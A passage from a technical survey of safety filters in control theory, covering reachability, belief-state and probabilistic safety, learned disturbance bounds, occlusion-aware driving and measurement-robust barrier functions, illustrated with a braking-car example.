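The set $E_{k+1}$ is $S_{k+1}$ shrunk to allow for the disturbance. In the definition of $S_k$, the words "for some $u$" come after $x$, so the action may depend on the state. Bertsekas and Rhodes describe a game in which nature picks the starting state, and then at each step the controller picks an action and nature picks a disturbance, each knowing all earlier moves. If the controller can measure the state exactly, it can guarantee success if and only if the system starts in $S_0$. For noisy measurements, the same paper gives only sufficient conditions.

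### Errors in distance and speed

Take the braking car again, 12 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s². Its value is $12-100/10=2$ metres. Now suppose these figures are estimates, which may be wrong by up to 1 metre and 1 metre per second. The car may really be 11 metres from the wall at 11 metres per second, and then its value is

$$11-\frac{11^2}{10}=-1.1\ \text{metres}.$$

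A crash is certain, but a filter that relies on certainty equivalence, treating the estimated state as the true one, computes a value of 2 and does not intervene. If the errors stay at their limits, the filter intervenes when the estimated distance reaches 10 metres. The car is then 9 metres from the wall and hits it at about 5.6 metres per second, compared with 3.3 if it had braked at once. Paudel and Borquez call this use of an estimate unsound.

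One repair is to check the worst state that fits the estimate. If $\hat p$ and $\hat v$ are the estimated distance and speed, the lowest value of $V$ among the possible states is $(\hat p-1)-(\hat v+1)^2/10$. The car must therefore start braking 13.1 metres from the wall instead of 10 at an estimated 10 metres per second, and 97.1 metres instead of 90 at 30 metres per second. The extra distance grows from 3.1 to 7.1 metres because the slope of $V$ with respect to speed is $-v/5$, so the same error in speed lowers $V$ more at higher speeds. A fixed threshold $\epsilon$ would be too small at high speed or needlessly large at low speed.

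This repair restores the guarantee for the car, but only because full braking is the best action in every state the car might be in, so the driver doesn't need to know the car's actual state.

### The same car on ice

On ice that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the car needs $100/4=25$ metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so its true value at 12 metres is −13. The formula does not include grip, so it still gives 2, even with exact sensors.

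The dynamic programming step fails here because distance and speed do not summarise the past. A car on ice and a car on a dry road can have the same distance and speed but need different distances to stop. If the driver touched the brakes for a second at 60 metres and lost only 2 metres per second, that is evidence of how well the car will brake at 12 metres. A controller with a memory could use this evidence, but a policy that depends only on the current distance and speed can't.

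If the driver first brakes 12 metres from the wall, the ice becomes evident after half a second, when the car's speed is 9 metres per second instead of the predicted 7.5. By then the wall is 7.25 metres away, and the car needs more than 20 metres to stop.

Including grip in the state completes the model, but the controller still has to brake the car to measure it. Control theorists use the term dual control for actions that both steer a system and yield information about it. Testing the brakes at 60 metres takes a little time but makes the rest of the drive safer. The theory in the previous section doesn't account for the information gained from such a test, because it assumes the controller already has the exact state.

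### Safe states that make an unsafe belief

Checking the worst possible state is not enough when different states need different actions. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a two-lane road, and an obstacle 30 metres ahead blocks one lane. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so it has to swerve. It clears the obstacle by 1 metre if it swerves into the free lane, but hits it if it enters the blocked lane, which the table below records as a margin of −1 metre.

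| Obstacle | Swerve left | Swerve right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the left lane | −1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| In the right lane | 1 m | −1 m | 1 m |
| In an unknown lane, worst case | −1 m | −1 m | −1 m |

Both possible states have a value of 1 metre, so a filter that checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. But a controller that doesn't know the lane has no action that works in both. Write $Q(x,u)$ for the smallest margin the system will meet if it takes action $u$ in state $x$ and does as well as possible afterwards. For any set $B$ of possible states,

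$$\max_{u}\min_{x\in B} Q(x,u)\ \le\ \min_{x\in B}\max_{u} Q(x,u).$$

The right side is the lowest value of $V$ in the set, here 1. The left side is the most that a controller can guarantee if it must choose before knowing $x$, here −1. For the braking car the two sides are equal. Flipping a coin in front of the obstacle does not give a guarantee, because the driver survives only half the time.

Whether a belief is safe also depends on what the sensors will detect later. At 45 metres from the obstacle, the car can still brake to a stop, whichever lane the obstacle is in. At 30 metres, it can no longer stop in time, but suppose it can swerve within 15 metres. If the camera can tell which lane the obstacle is in from 20 metres away, the car can continue until then and swerve into the other lane. With the same dynamics and obstacle, but a camera that can tell only from 10 metres away, no controller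 can guarantee safety once the car is 30 metres away.

Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, give an example with six states and two actions, blue and red. State 6 is a failure, and state 5 leads to failure whatever the controller does. A controller that knows the state can guarantee safety when the system starts in any of states 1 to 4, by choosing blue in state 3 and red in state 4. But the sensors can't reliably tell state 3 from state 4. As a result, one controller can guarantee safety from starting states 1, 2 and 3, and another from 1, 2 and 4, but no controller can guarantee it from all four.

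With exact knowledge of the state, there is always a largest safe set, but this example has two candidates. Neither contains the other, and their union is not safe. The states also no longer divide into those that are safe and those from which the disturbance can force a failure, because the outcome from state 3 depends on how the controller resolves its uncertainty. Yang and Ozay use this to search for a combination of disturbance and sensor noise that makes a given controller fail.

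States 1 and 2 are safe under both controllers, although the system must later pass through state 3 or 4. The controller stores its first observation and can use it to choose the right action there. State 3 is therefore safe for a controller that arrives from a known initial state but dangerous for one that starts there, so safety depends on the information the controller has.

### The belief as a new state

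Control theorists therefore used the controller's belief as the state. The controller always has access to this belief, and a belief that accounts for every past action and observation summarises the past, so the state is again exactly known and complete.

*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces worst-case control of uncertain systems to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. In this tradition, called set-membership control, the belief is the set of states that fit the observations, given bounds on the disturbance and the sensor noise. To update the belief, the controller moves every state in the set forward under the chosen action and every allowed disturbance, then deletes the states that contradict the new measurement.

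Suppose a car is known to be between 60 and 62 metres from the wall and approaching it at between 9 and 11 metres per second. After one second at constant speed, it is between 49 and 53 metres away. The range sensor now reads 50 metres, with an error of up to 1.5 metres, which rules out any distance beyond 51.5 metres. The distance also limits the possible speed. If the car is 51.5 metres away, it can't be going faster than 10.5 metres per second, because it would then be closer even if it had started at 62 metres.

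Write $B^+(u,y)$ for the set that results from action $u$ and observation $y$. The recursion for the value then has the same form as before, with $B$ in place of $x$:

$$V_k(B)=\min\Big\{\min_{x\in B} l(x),\ \ \max_{u}\min_{y} V_{k+1}\big(B^+(u,y)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the margin of the worst state in the set. In the second, the controller must pick one action for the whole of $B$, which the car in front of the obstacle could not do. The minimum runs over every observation that could follow. An observation that splits $B$ into smaller sets makes the next choice easier, so the recursion balances the benefit of testing the brakes or looking at the road again against the distance lost.

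In *Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1973) introduced the term "sufficiently informative function" for a summary of the past that is good enough for worst-case decisions, by analogy with the sufficient statistic of probability theory. They also identified conditions under which the best controller splits into an estimator, which computes the summary, and an actuator, which uses it to choose an action. The split makes the controller easier to compute only in what they describe as a limited class of problems.

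The idea carries over to nonlinear games. Baras and Patel (1998), in *Robust Control of Set-Valued Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, studied nonlinear systems with persistent bounded noise. They wanted to limit the noise's effect on a chosen output rather than avoid a failure set, but the step from observations to beliefs is the same. They summarise the past in an information state, a function on the state space closely related to the set of states the system could be in. The original game, in which the controller sees only measurements, is equivalent to a game with full information, where the information state is the state and the measurements act as the disturbance.

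*Partially Observed Differential Games, Infinite Dimensional HJI Equations, and Nonlinear H∞ Control* (James and Baras, 1996) derives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation of the new game in continuous time. It proves that the game's value function is a viscosity solution of this equation and that the best controls depend on the observations only through the information state. The theory of the previous section therefore has a full counterpart for a controller with imperfect sensors. However, the equation is set in a space of functions, which no grid can cover.

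### Why the new state has no fixed size

In the example of the car on the straight road, the belief started as a rectangle in the plane of distance and speed, which four numbers can describe. One second later, it had become a slanted parallelogram, because the faster the car, the closer it now is. The measurement then cut off a corner and left a pentagon. Further steps can add more corners, and nonlinear dynamics also curve the edges. No list of fixed length can describe every set that can arise, and in this sense the space of beliefs is infinite-dimensional.

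A grid makes the number of possible beliefs finite but still very large. A belief is the set of cells the state might be in, so a single variable with 100 cells has $2^{100}$ possible beliefs, or about $10^{30}$. Two variables with 100 cells each give $10{,}000$ cells and about $10^{3010}$ beliefs, while a known state on the same grid requires storing only $10{,}000$ values. Special structure can greatly reduce the number of beliefs. For example, if the belief about one variable is always an unbroken interval, its two ends describe it, and 100 cells allow only 5,050 intervals.

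Bertsekas and Rhodes acknowledged in 1971 that dynamic programming over beliefs solves the problem in principle, but they chose not to use it because it seemed to bring in all the complications of dual control. They restricted themselves to linear systems and convex sets, and replaced the exact belief with an ellipsoid that contains it. A centre and a matrix describe an ellipsoid completely, so it keeps the same form however many measurements arrive. The engineer can also compute in advance the largest size it will have at each step.

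Bertsekas and Rhodes then turn the problem back into one with a known state. Suppose a vehicle has to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre of its lane and its position estimate is wrong by at most 0.4 metres. If the estimate stays within 1.1 metres of the centre, the vehicle stays within 1.5 metres. The controller knows the estimate exactly, so the estimate can serve as the state. The estimate jumps a little whenever a measurement corrects it, and the method treats these jumps as a disturbance with a known bound. The backward recursion for an exactly known state then applies to the estimate, with the 1.1-metre limit.

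The resulting guarantee is sound but conservative. The ellipsoid includes states that the measurements have ruled out, and the method lets the estimation error take any value in the ellipsoid at each step, although errors at successive steps are related. A vehicle may therefore fail the test and still be controllable. Bertsekas and Rhodes expected sharper conditions to require an impractical amount of computation during operation. The method also assumes convex sets, which excludes the obstacle with a free lane on one side or the other, because the safe positions there do not form a convex set. The method therefore covers problems where a margin around the estimate is enough, but not those where the controller must gather more information before committing to an action.

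### Probabilities in place of sets

The alternative is to describe disturbances and sensor noise by probabilities. The belief is then a distribution, and the controller tries to make the probability of staying safe as high as possible. Lesser and Oishi worked this out for stochastic hybrid systems, which combine continuous variables such as a temperature with discrete modes such as a heater that is on or off. For a safe region $K$ and a horizon of $N$ steps, the quantity to maximise is

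$$\Pr\big[x_n\in K\ \text{for all } n=0,\dots,N\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{n=0}^{N}\mathbf{1}_K(x_n)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_K$ is 1 inside $K$ and 0 outside. A single factor of zero makes the whole product zero, just as a single violation decides the minimum margin.

The ordinary belief, the distribution of the current state given the observations, turns out to be the wrong summary for this purpose. Imagine a robot that has just crossed a room with a hole in the floor and is now certainly on the far side. Its current state is safe with probability 1, but there was a 10 percent chance that it drove over the hole on the way. In Lesser and Oishi (2014), *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, the authors proved that a different statistic is sufficient and that dynamic programming over it is valid. It gives the probability that the system is now in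 a certain state and that all its earlier states were safe. After action $u$ and observation $y$, this information state $\sigma$ becomes

$$\sigma'(x')=\frac{\gamma(y\mid x')}{p(y\mid\sigma,u)}\int_K \tau(x'\mid x,u)\,\sigma(x)\,dx,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability density of the next state, $\gamma$ that of the observation, and $p$ a scaling factor. An ordinary Bayesian update would integrate over all states. Here the integral covers only $K$, so any probability that has leaked out of the safe region is lost for good. For the robot, 0.9 remains.

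The value function over information states has a useful structure. Consider a plan that fixes an action for now and a further plan for each observation that may follow, and let $\alpha(x)$ be the probability that the plan keeps the system safe from state $x$. The best plan for a given $\sigma$ achieves

$$V(\sigma)=\sup_{\alpha}\int \alpha(x)\,\sigma(x)\,dx.$$

$V$ is convex because it is the upper envelope of linear functions, so the value of a mixture of two information states is at most the average of their values. It can be lower than the average because the controller must choose a common action for both states. For example, the car in front of the obstacle can be safe with probability 1 if it knows the lane. If both lanes are equally likely, the average of the two values is still 1, but the best plan succeeds only half the time.

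The difficulty is the number of plans. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are two plans when one decision is left, $2\times 2^{10}=2{,}048$ when two are left, and about $2.6\times10^{33}$ when three are left. With continuous observations, the number of plans is infinite.

### What the approximations keep

In *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lesser and Oishi (2014) describe two ways to represent $\sigma$ with finitely many numbers. The first divides the safe region into cells and adds a single state for everything outside, so $\sigma$ becomes a list of probabilities. They prove that the error in the safety probability is at most proportional to the width of the cells. The second keeps the variables continuous and represents $\sigma$ as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. Because $\mathbf{1}_K$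 jumps at the edge of $K$, $\sigma$ would stop being a Gaussian mixture after the first update, so they replace $\mathbf{1}_K$ with a sum of bell curves too. The resulting error depends on the total area between $\mathbf{1}_K$ and its replacement, which can be small even though the replacement always oscillates near the edge.

In both cases they also reduce the number of plans by keeping only the best plan for each of a sample of information states and by sorting the observations into a finite number of bins. Leaving out plans cannot raise the maximum, so with suitable bins the computed probability is a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe.

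That bound applies to the approximated system, though, and the approximation of the state can err in either direction. In Lesser and Oishi's test case, a controller has to keep a room between 17.5 and 22 degrees for five time steps, with one heater and a noisy thermometer. The computed safety probability fell when they refined the grid cells from 0.1 to 0.01 degrees, so the coarser grid had been too optimistic. The policy hardly changed, and every version turned the heater off when the initial estimate was above about 18.7 degrees. This suggests that finding a good policy may take much less computation than reliably estimating its safety probability.

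The room has one continuous variable. The computation took 50 seconds with cells of 0.1 degrees and coarse bins for the thermometer readings, and about 30 hours with the finest cells and bins. The Gaussian mixture took 6 to 93 minutes. Lesser and Oishi present these as the first numerical results for the problem. They expected the methods to work for "no more than two or three" continuous dimensions, fewer than a grid could handle with a known state.

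Linear systems with Gaussian noise are much easier, because the belief remains a single bell curve. A Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, computes its mean and spread. The spread doesn't depend on the values measured, so the engineer can calculate it before the system starts, and only the mean remains uncertain. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Filter-Based Abstractions for Safe Planning of Partially Observable Dynamical Systems*, used this to plan routes that reach a goal and avoid obstacles. They divided the space of possible means into regions and built a finite model, called an abstraction, with a probability for each move between regions. These probabilities have no exact formula, so they gave each one an interval and looked for the plan with the best worst case.

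To extend the result from the mean to the true state, Badings and colleagues enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by a precomputed bound on the estimation error. A bell curve never reaches zero, so no finite bound covers every error, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. In return, the method handled systems with six state variables, tens of thousands of regions and millions of transitions. Badings and colleagues note that earlier abstractions for more general beliefs were slow even with one variable. The gain depends on a special structure in which the spread of the belief doesn't depend on the route. A detour for a better view then has no value, which removes the difficult part of the problem.

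The general problem is hard even with only a few possible states. With ten states, a belief is a list of ten probabilities that add up to 1, and there are infinitely many such lists. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019) study partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), models in which actions change a hidden state at random and the controller sees only noisy signals of it. They point out that solving POMDPs exactly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They propose to prove safety without solving the POMDP, using a barrier certificate, a function of the belief whose changes as the belief is updated show that no unsafe belief can be reached.

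In their paper, a belief is unsafe if the total probability of the failure states exceeds a limit $\lambda$. This requirement is weaker than Lesser and Oishi's because it applies to each moment separately. With $\lambda$ at 1 percent, a system with an independent 1 percent risk of failure at each of 100 steps would meet the requirement at every step but still fail at least once in 63 percent of runs.

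### Why engineers kept the small state

Engineers who wanted a guarantee for a real machine thus had to choose between an exact theory they could not compute and approximations that worked for simple systems, such as a room with a heater. *Safety Verification of Output Feedback Controllers for Nonlinear Systems* (2016) points out that even tracking the estimate along with the true state doubles the number of variables, which severely limits methods based on grids. For the race car with five variables, a grid with 100 points per dimension would grow from $10^{10}$ to $10^{20}$ points, and the memory required would grow from 80 gigabytes to 800 million terabytes.

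The paper therefore recommends a different order, in which the engineer first designs a controller and computes its safe set as if the state were known, then adds an estimator that converges quickly, and finally works out how much of the safe set remains safe when the controller uses the estimate. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still follows this order. It describes designing a controller directly from measurements as distinctly more difficult, and starts instead with a simple controller that keeps the system inside a small region when the state is known. It then assumes a bound on the estimation error and proves that the true system stays in the region when the same controller uses the estimate.

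For many machines this is a sensible trade-off. A car with a decent range sensor and speedometer loses three metres of road at 10 metres per second, and the engineer avoids a computation that would never finish. But the trade-off depends on the error bound, and an engineer can bound errors only in variables that are in the state. A bound of 1 metre and 1 metre per second covers the faulty readings at 12 metres from the wall, but it does not account for ice, which is not in the state.

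## Safety filters with uncertain models and limited sensing, from 2013

Engineers who kept a small designed state still faced unknowns, such as brakes they hadn't fully tested, rooms they hadn't mapped and traffic they couldn't see. From about 2013, researchers represented each unknown as something the reachability computation already handles, such as a disturbance bound or a larger failure set. This usually preserves some form of guarantee, but the guarantee depends on a new assumption.

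### Learning the disturbance bound

An engineer normally has to choose the disturbance bound, which determines the size of the safe set, before the machine runs. In 2013 Aswani and colleagues published a method in which a robot learned a better model as it ran but used it only to improve performance, while the safety constraints still relied on the original model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) went further and had the robot learn the disturbance bound.

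They treat the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function $d(x)$ of the state. The robot compares its measured rate of change with the model's prediction, and the difference is a noisy sample of $d$ at that state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to scattered samples, then gives every state an estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is larger where data are scarce. With a single disturbance, the bound at each state is

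$$\hat{\mathcal D}(x)=\big[\bar d(x)-z\,\sigma(x),\ \bar d(x)+z\,\sigma(x)\big],$$

where $z=1.96$ gives 95 percent confidence. The solver uses this interval in the Hamiltonian in place of a fixed one.

Suppose tests of the braking car show an average loss of 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25. The interval then reaches about 1 m/s², so the solver uses a braking rate of 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 12.5 metres from 10 metres per second. If further tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the stopping distance falls to 11.6 metres.

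The 95 percent applies to each state separately. If the errors at 20 states were independent, the bound would hold at all of them only 36 percent of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are related, so the true figure is higher, but still below 95 percent.

Fisac and colleagues prove that if the bound is correct at every state where $V=c$, for some $c\ge 0$, the safety-preserving policy keeps the value from falling below $c$, even if the bound is wrong elsewhere. The system moves continuously, so it would have to cross that level first, and there the policy works as computed. For example, if the model omits ice that lies only within a metre of the wall, a car that starts with a value of at least 1 and brakes in time stops before it reaches the ice.

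Which level is trustworthy isn't known in advance, and a filter that waits until $V=0$ may act too late. Fisac and colleagues therefore propose updating the probability that a trustworthy level exists between zero and the current value during operation. The safety policy takes over if this probability falls too low. Existing numerical methods could evaluate the probability at only about 25 points, so in their experiments they checked the bound only at the current state. This check gives the weaker guarantee that, with at least the computed probability, the safety policy keeps the value from falling at that moment.

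They tested the method on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which had to stay between the floor and a ceiling of 2.8 metres. The state consisted of height and vertical speed. In one flight, a learning controller started with all its gains at zero and let the vehicle drop. The filter stopped the fall with full thrust, and after about a minute the controller could roughly follow its target height. In another flight, the disturbance bound learned from the first ten seconds of data was too narrow, which made the safe set too large. The measured disturbances came close to the edge of the bound, so the check repeatedly triggered the safety policy until a better bound was ready.

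In the last experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor hit the ground several times without the check, but stayed away from the affected region with it. This is good evidence for monitoring the model as well as the value. However, a motion-capture system supplied the state throughout, and the theory assumes the state is fully observed.

Old data can become misleading if the machine changes. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the engineer a parameter for how much to trust the old data. At full trust, the new disturbance set contains the old one, and the predicted trajectories cover both old and new data. At lower trust, the predicted trajectories must still cover all the new data but may leave out some of the old. The engineer then repeats the reachability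 analysis to check whether enough safety margin remains.

### Unseen space as an obstacle

A robot in an unfamiliar building may have a good model of itself but no map. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) puts all space the robot has not yet seen into the failure set. The margin function is positive only in space the sensors have found to be free, and the rest of the computation is unchanged. The robot never enters unseen space, so it can't hit an obstacle there.

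For the braking car, this means driving slowly enough to stop within the visible road. It may travel at 20 metres per second with 40 metres of clear road in view, but at only 10 metres per second with 10 metres in view.

In a static world, the known free space can only grow. The last safe set therefore remains valid while the computer works on the next one, so a slow update restricts the robot's movement for longer but doesn't make it less safe. In simulations of a car with three state variables, a full update took between 21 and 52 seconds on average. Bajcsy and colleagues reduced this to about one second by starting from the previous value function and recomputing only the states affected by newly seen space. This shortcut can make the safe set too small but not too large, and in the tests it wrongly excluded at most about half a percent of the states.

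The filter intervened more often with a camera than with a lidar, a laser scanner that scans in all directions, because the camera left more space unseen. In a simulated building, a neural-network planner without the filter drove the robot into a door that blocked most of its view. With the filter, the robot first turned on the spot, which revealed enough free space to pass through the doorway. The same planner drove a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, into a chair, but the robot reached its goal when the filter was added.

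The theory assumes that detection is perfect within the sensor's range, that the robot's state is known and that nothing else moves. For the TurtleBot test, the researchers made the map in advance, because live mapping was slow and inaccurate, and then revealed only the part in the camera's view. The experiment therefore did not test the effect of faulty detection.

### Traffic out of sight

A moving obstacle can come out of unseen space into a region the robot has already marked as free. The robot can also lose sight of an obstacle, for example when a camera fails. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) studies a car that tracks a moving obstacle, such as a cat, and may lose sight of it at any moment.

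A car that will continue to see the cat can plan to pass on whichever side the cat leaves free. If the car may lose sight of the cat, it needs a path that avoids every place the cat could reach. Laine and colleagues therefore make the car commit to a whole plan first and let the obstacle respond. Two Hamilton-Jacobi equations solve this game. The first gives the set $R(t)$ of states that the obstacle could reach within $t$ seconds of its last known state. A cat that can run at 5 metres per second in any direction, for example, could be anywhere within 10 metres after two seconds. The worst case over this set defines a new margin,

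$$\hat l(x,t)=\min_{z\in R(t)} l(x,z),$$

where $x$ is the state of the car and $z$ that of the obstacle. The second equation finds the car states from which some plan keeps $\hat l$ non-negative. The opponent no longer appears in it, since $R(t)$ already includes everything the obstacle might do.

The resulting set of joint states is the eyes-closed safety kernel. For the guarantee to hold, the car must stay inside this set even while the sensors work, because they could fail at any time. This restricts ordinary driving too. Laine and colleagues computed the kernel for two simple vehicles over five seconds, with the controlled vehicle a third faster than the other. Unless the vehicles were already in collision, escape was impossible only where the controlled vehicle was heading toward the other and couldn't turn away in time.

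The method was not tested on a robot. It also requires the car to recognise at once that its observations have become unreliable. If an obstacle moves at 3 metres per second and the car takes half a second to notice the problem, the obstacle may be 1.5 metres from the position the calculation starts from.

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) considers a road user that the car has not seen yet but will be able to see later. Earlier planners with a safety guarantee avoided every place that a hidden vehicle could reach during the planning period. This approach is sound but ignores the car's ability to react once the other vehicle appears.

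Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 metres per second and can stop in 10 metres. From 30 metres away, it can see only 20 metres into the side road, where vehicles travel at up to 15 metres per second. A hidden vehicle could reach the junction in 1.3 seconds, so the older method finds no safe plan to cross. At 10 metres from the junction, the car will be able to see 50 metres into the side road. Any vehicle still hidden then would need at least 3.3 seconds to reach the junction, while the car needs only two seconds to drive the 20 metres needed to clear it. The car can therefore keep its speed until that point, then cross if it sees no vehicle in the side road and brake if it does.

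Zhang and Fisac turn this reasoning into an exact condition. Let $\mathcal H(t)$ be the set of states that the other vehicle could reach by time $t$ without having come into view. Let $\mathcal D(t)$ be its danger zone, the states from which it could force a collision even after the car has seen it. The car can guarantee safety if and only if it has a trajectory that avoids the known obstacles and satisfies

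$$\mathcal H(t)\cap\mathcal D(t)=\emptyset\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0.$$

The danger zone comes from an ordinary pursuit game with full information, like those of Isaacs.

In the driving simulator CARLA, the new planner drove faster over a blind hilltop than an older method that avoided every reachable place. At a junction where parked trucks blocked the view, the older method always stopped and stayed there, while the new planner crossed when it was safe. Behind a slow truck, the older method never left its lane. The new planner dropped back to see past the truck, moved out, and then overtook, or returned to its lane if an oncoming car appeared.

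The proof covers one hidden adversary at a time, so a planner must treat any others in the older, more cautious way. The simulations supplied the true states of all visible vehicles. The prototype chose among a fixed set of evasive manoeuvres because solving the full game was too slow.

### One value function for many conditions

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) compute a family of reachable sets in advance and look up the right one when conditions change. In simulations, this kept systems safe as the machine or its surroundings changed. The formula for the braking car, $V=p-v^2/2a$, describes such a family if the available braking $a$ is an input. In general, one can treat the parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. This is less pessimistic than treating it as a disturbance, but on a grid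 it adds as much computation as any other state variable.

The lookup requires the parameter's current value, and even a correct result may come too late to keep the system safe. At 20 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, the car's value is 10 metres on a dry road. If the road turns to ice at that moment and $a$ drops to 2, the value becomes −5 metres and a crash is unavoidable. The update preserves safety only if the system is inside the new safe set when the parameter changes.

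*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the method to people. The parameters describe what a person might do and how confident the robot is in its prediction. The set of places the person could reach changes with these parameters.

A few parameters can't describe every arrangement of obstacles in a room. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, instead trained a neural network to predict the value from the robot's position and heading, a disturbance bound and a lidar scan with 100 readings. They generated 1,000 environments with up to ten round obstacles each, computed the values for each environment on a grid, and trained the network to reproduce those values and their gradients.

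During operation, the filter estimates the disturbance bound from recent motion. If a robot commands 1 metre per second for two seconds but moves only 1.6 metres, the average disturbance is 0.2 metres per second. The filter discards the extremes from a window of such estimates and sets the bound to the mean plus two standard deviations. A robot that steps from carpet onto a slippery floor therefore uses the carpet's bound at first.

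Lin and colleagues corrected for the network's errors by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to set a threshold that keeps the chance of a given error below a chosen level. They found that the network overestimated the value by more than 0.22 metres at no more than 10 percent of the points, 0.49 metres at no more than 1 percent, and 0.99 metres at no more than 0.1 percent. They set the filter to intervene at a value of 0.49 metres. The percentages apply to individual points from 100 further environments of the same artificial kind, not to whole journeys. If a robot made ten independent checks a second at the 1 percent level, about six checks a minute could have an error larger than 0.49 metres.

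Training on squared error also averages over what hidden space might contain, whereas the method of Bajcsy and colleagues counts that space as an obstacle. Suppose two training rooms give the same scan, but one has a second obstacle behind a pillar. If the true values at some position are 1.4 metres and −0.2 metres, the best prediction under squared error is their average, 0.6 metres. The filter would then allow the planner's action in both rooms, although the method of Bajcsy and colleagues would reject it.

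The filter ran on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with several walking controllers and without retraining. Lin and colleagues report that it maintained safety in narrow corridors, on rough ground, around moving obstacles and when a person tried to steer the robot into a collision. These demonstrations are encouraging, but they don't extend the guarantee to surroundings unlike those in the calibration data.

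### Errors in the state estimate

All of these methods need an accurate estimate of the robot's own state. Control barrier functions can allow for an error in it if the engineer knows how large the error may be. Write the barrier condition as $B(x,u)\ge 0$, where $B(x,u)=\nabla h(x)\cdot f_c(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))$. Suppose the estimate $\hat x$ is within a distance $e$ of the true state, and that the dynamics are linear in the action. If $B$ changes by at most $L_1+L_2\|u\|$ per unit of error, the condition

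$$B(\hat x,u)\ \ge\ e\,\big(L_1+L_2\|u\|\big)$$

ensures that $B(x,u)\ge 0$ at the true state. The allowance grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state can also mean an error in what the action does.

For the braking car, one can check the worst state directly. At an estimated speed of 20 metres per second and distance of 50 metres, the ordinary barrier filter from the first section requires braking of 2.5 m/s². If the speed estimate may be wrong by 1 metre per second and the distance estimate by 1 metre, the required braking rises to 3.8 m/s², and full braking starts at an estimated distance of 45.1 metres instead of 40.

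In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) introduced barrier functions with this type of allowance and tested them on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. They also used the theory to work out how much error they could tolerate in a learned perception system and how to sample its training data.

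An engineer still has to find a barrier function for which some available action always satisfies the stricter condition. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) construct one with backup sets, a method that starts with a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe and expands it into a larger one. They tested this on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera, and report that it was more robust than standard barrier functions.

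The error bound is hard to obtain for a camera, since a neural network may be accurate on most images and far off on a few. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) designs a robust controller without knowing the size of the error, and demonstrates it in simulation. The size must still affect how safe the controller can be, because no controller can protect a car 50 metres from a wall if its only range sensor may be wrong by 100 metres. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) continues this line of work.

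### Finding the images that cause failure

Reachability can also test a camera-based controller that has no filter. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) starts from a simulator that can render the image $I(x)$ the camera would record in state $x$. The controller $\pi$ turns this image into an action, so the whole loop becomes a system with no free control,

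$$\dot x=f\big(x,\pi(I(x))\big).$$

The backward reachable tube of this system contains the states from which this controller will fail, even if a better one could still avoid failure. The images the controller receives along the way are the inputs that lead to the failure.

The method searches over states because there are far too many possible images. Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to taxi, and its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. A grid with 100 points per variable needs a million rendered images. There are about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible grey-scale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels per pixel.

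*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the failures to add a module that takes over when the controller receives such an image, or to refine the controller offline so that it handles similar images better.

A failure found in this way shows that the controller is unsafe in the simulator, and engineers can replay it. The evidence that a state outside the tube is safe is weaker, because the analysis holds only for the simulator's lighting and scenery, and a real camera may record a different image in the same state.

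### The assumptions that remain

| Method | What may be unknown | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Error in the model | The controller knows the state, and the statistical model suits the disturbance |
| Bajcsy and colleagues | The map | Detection is correct within range, and nothing else moves |
| Laine and colleagues | Where an obstacle goes after sensors fail | The car notices the failure at once and knows the obstacle's limits |
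| Zhang and Fisac | A road user out of view | The car detects it correctly once it is in view and knows its limits |
| Borquez and colleagues | Future changes in conditions | The controller can measure the new parameters in time |
| Lin and colleagues | Obstacles and disturbance | Scans and surroundings resemble the calibration data |
| Dean and colleagues; Cosner and colleagues | The exact state | The engineer has a valid error bound |

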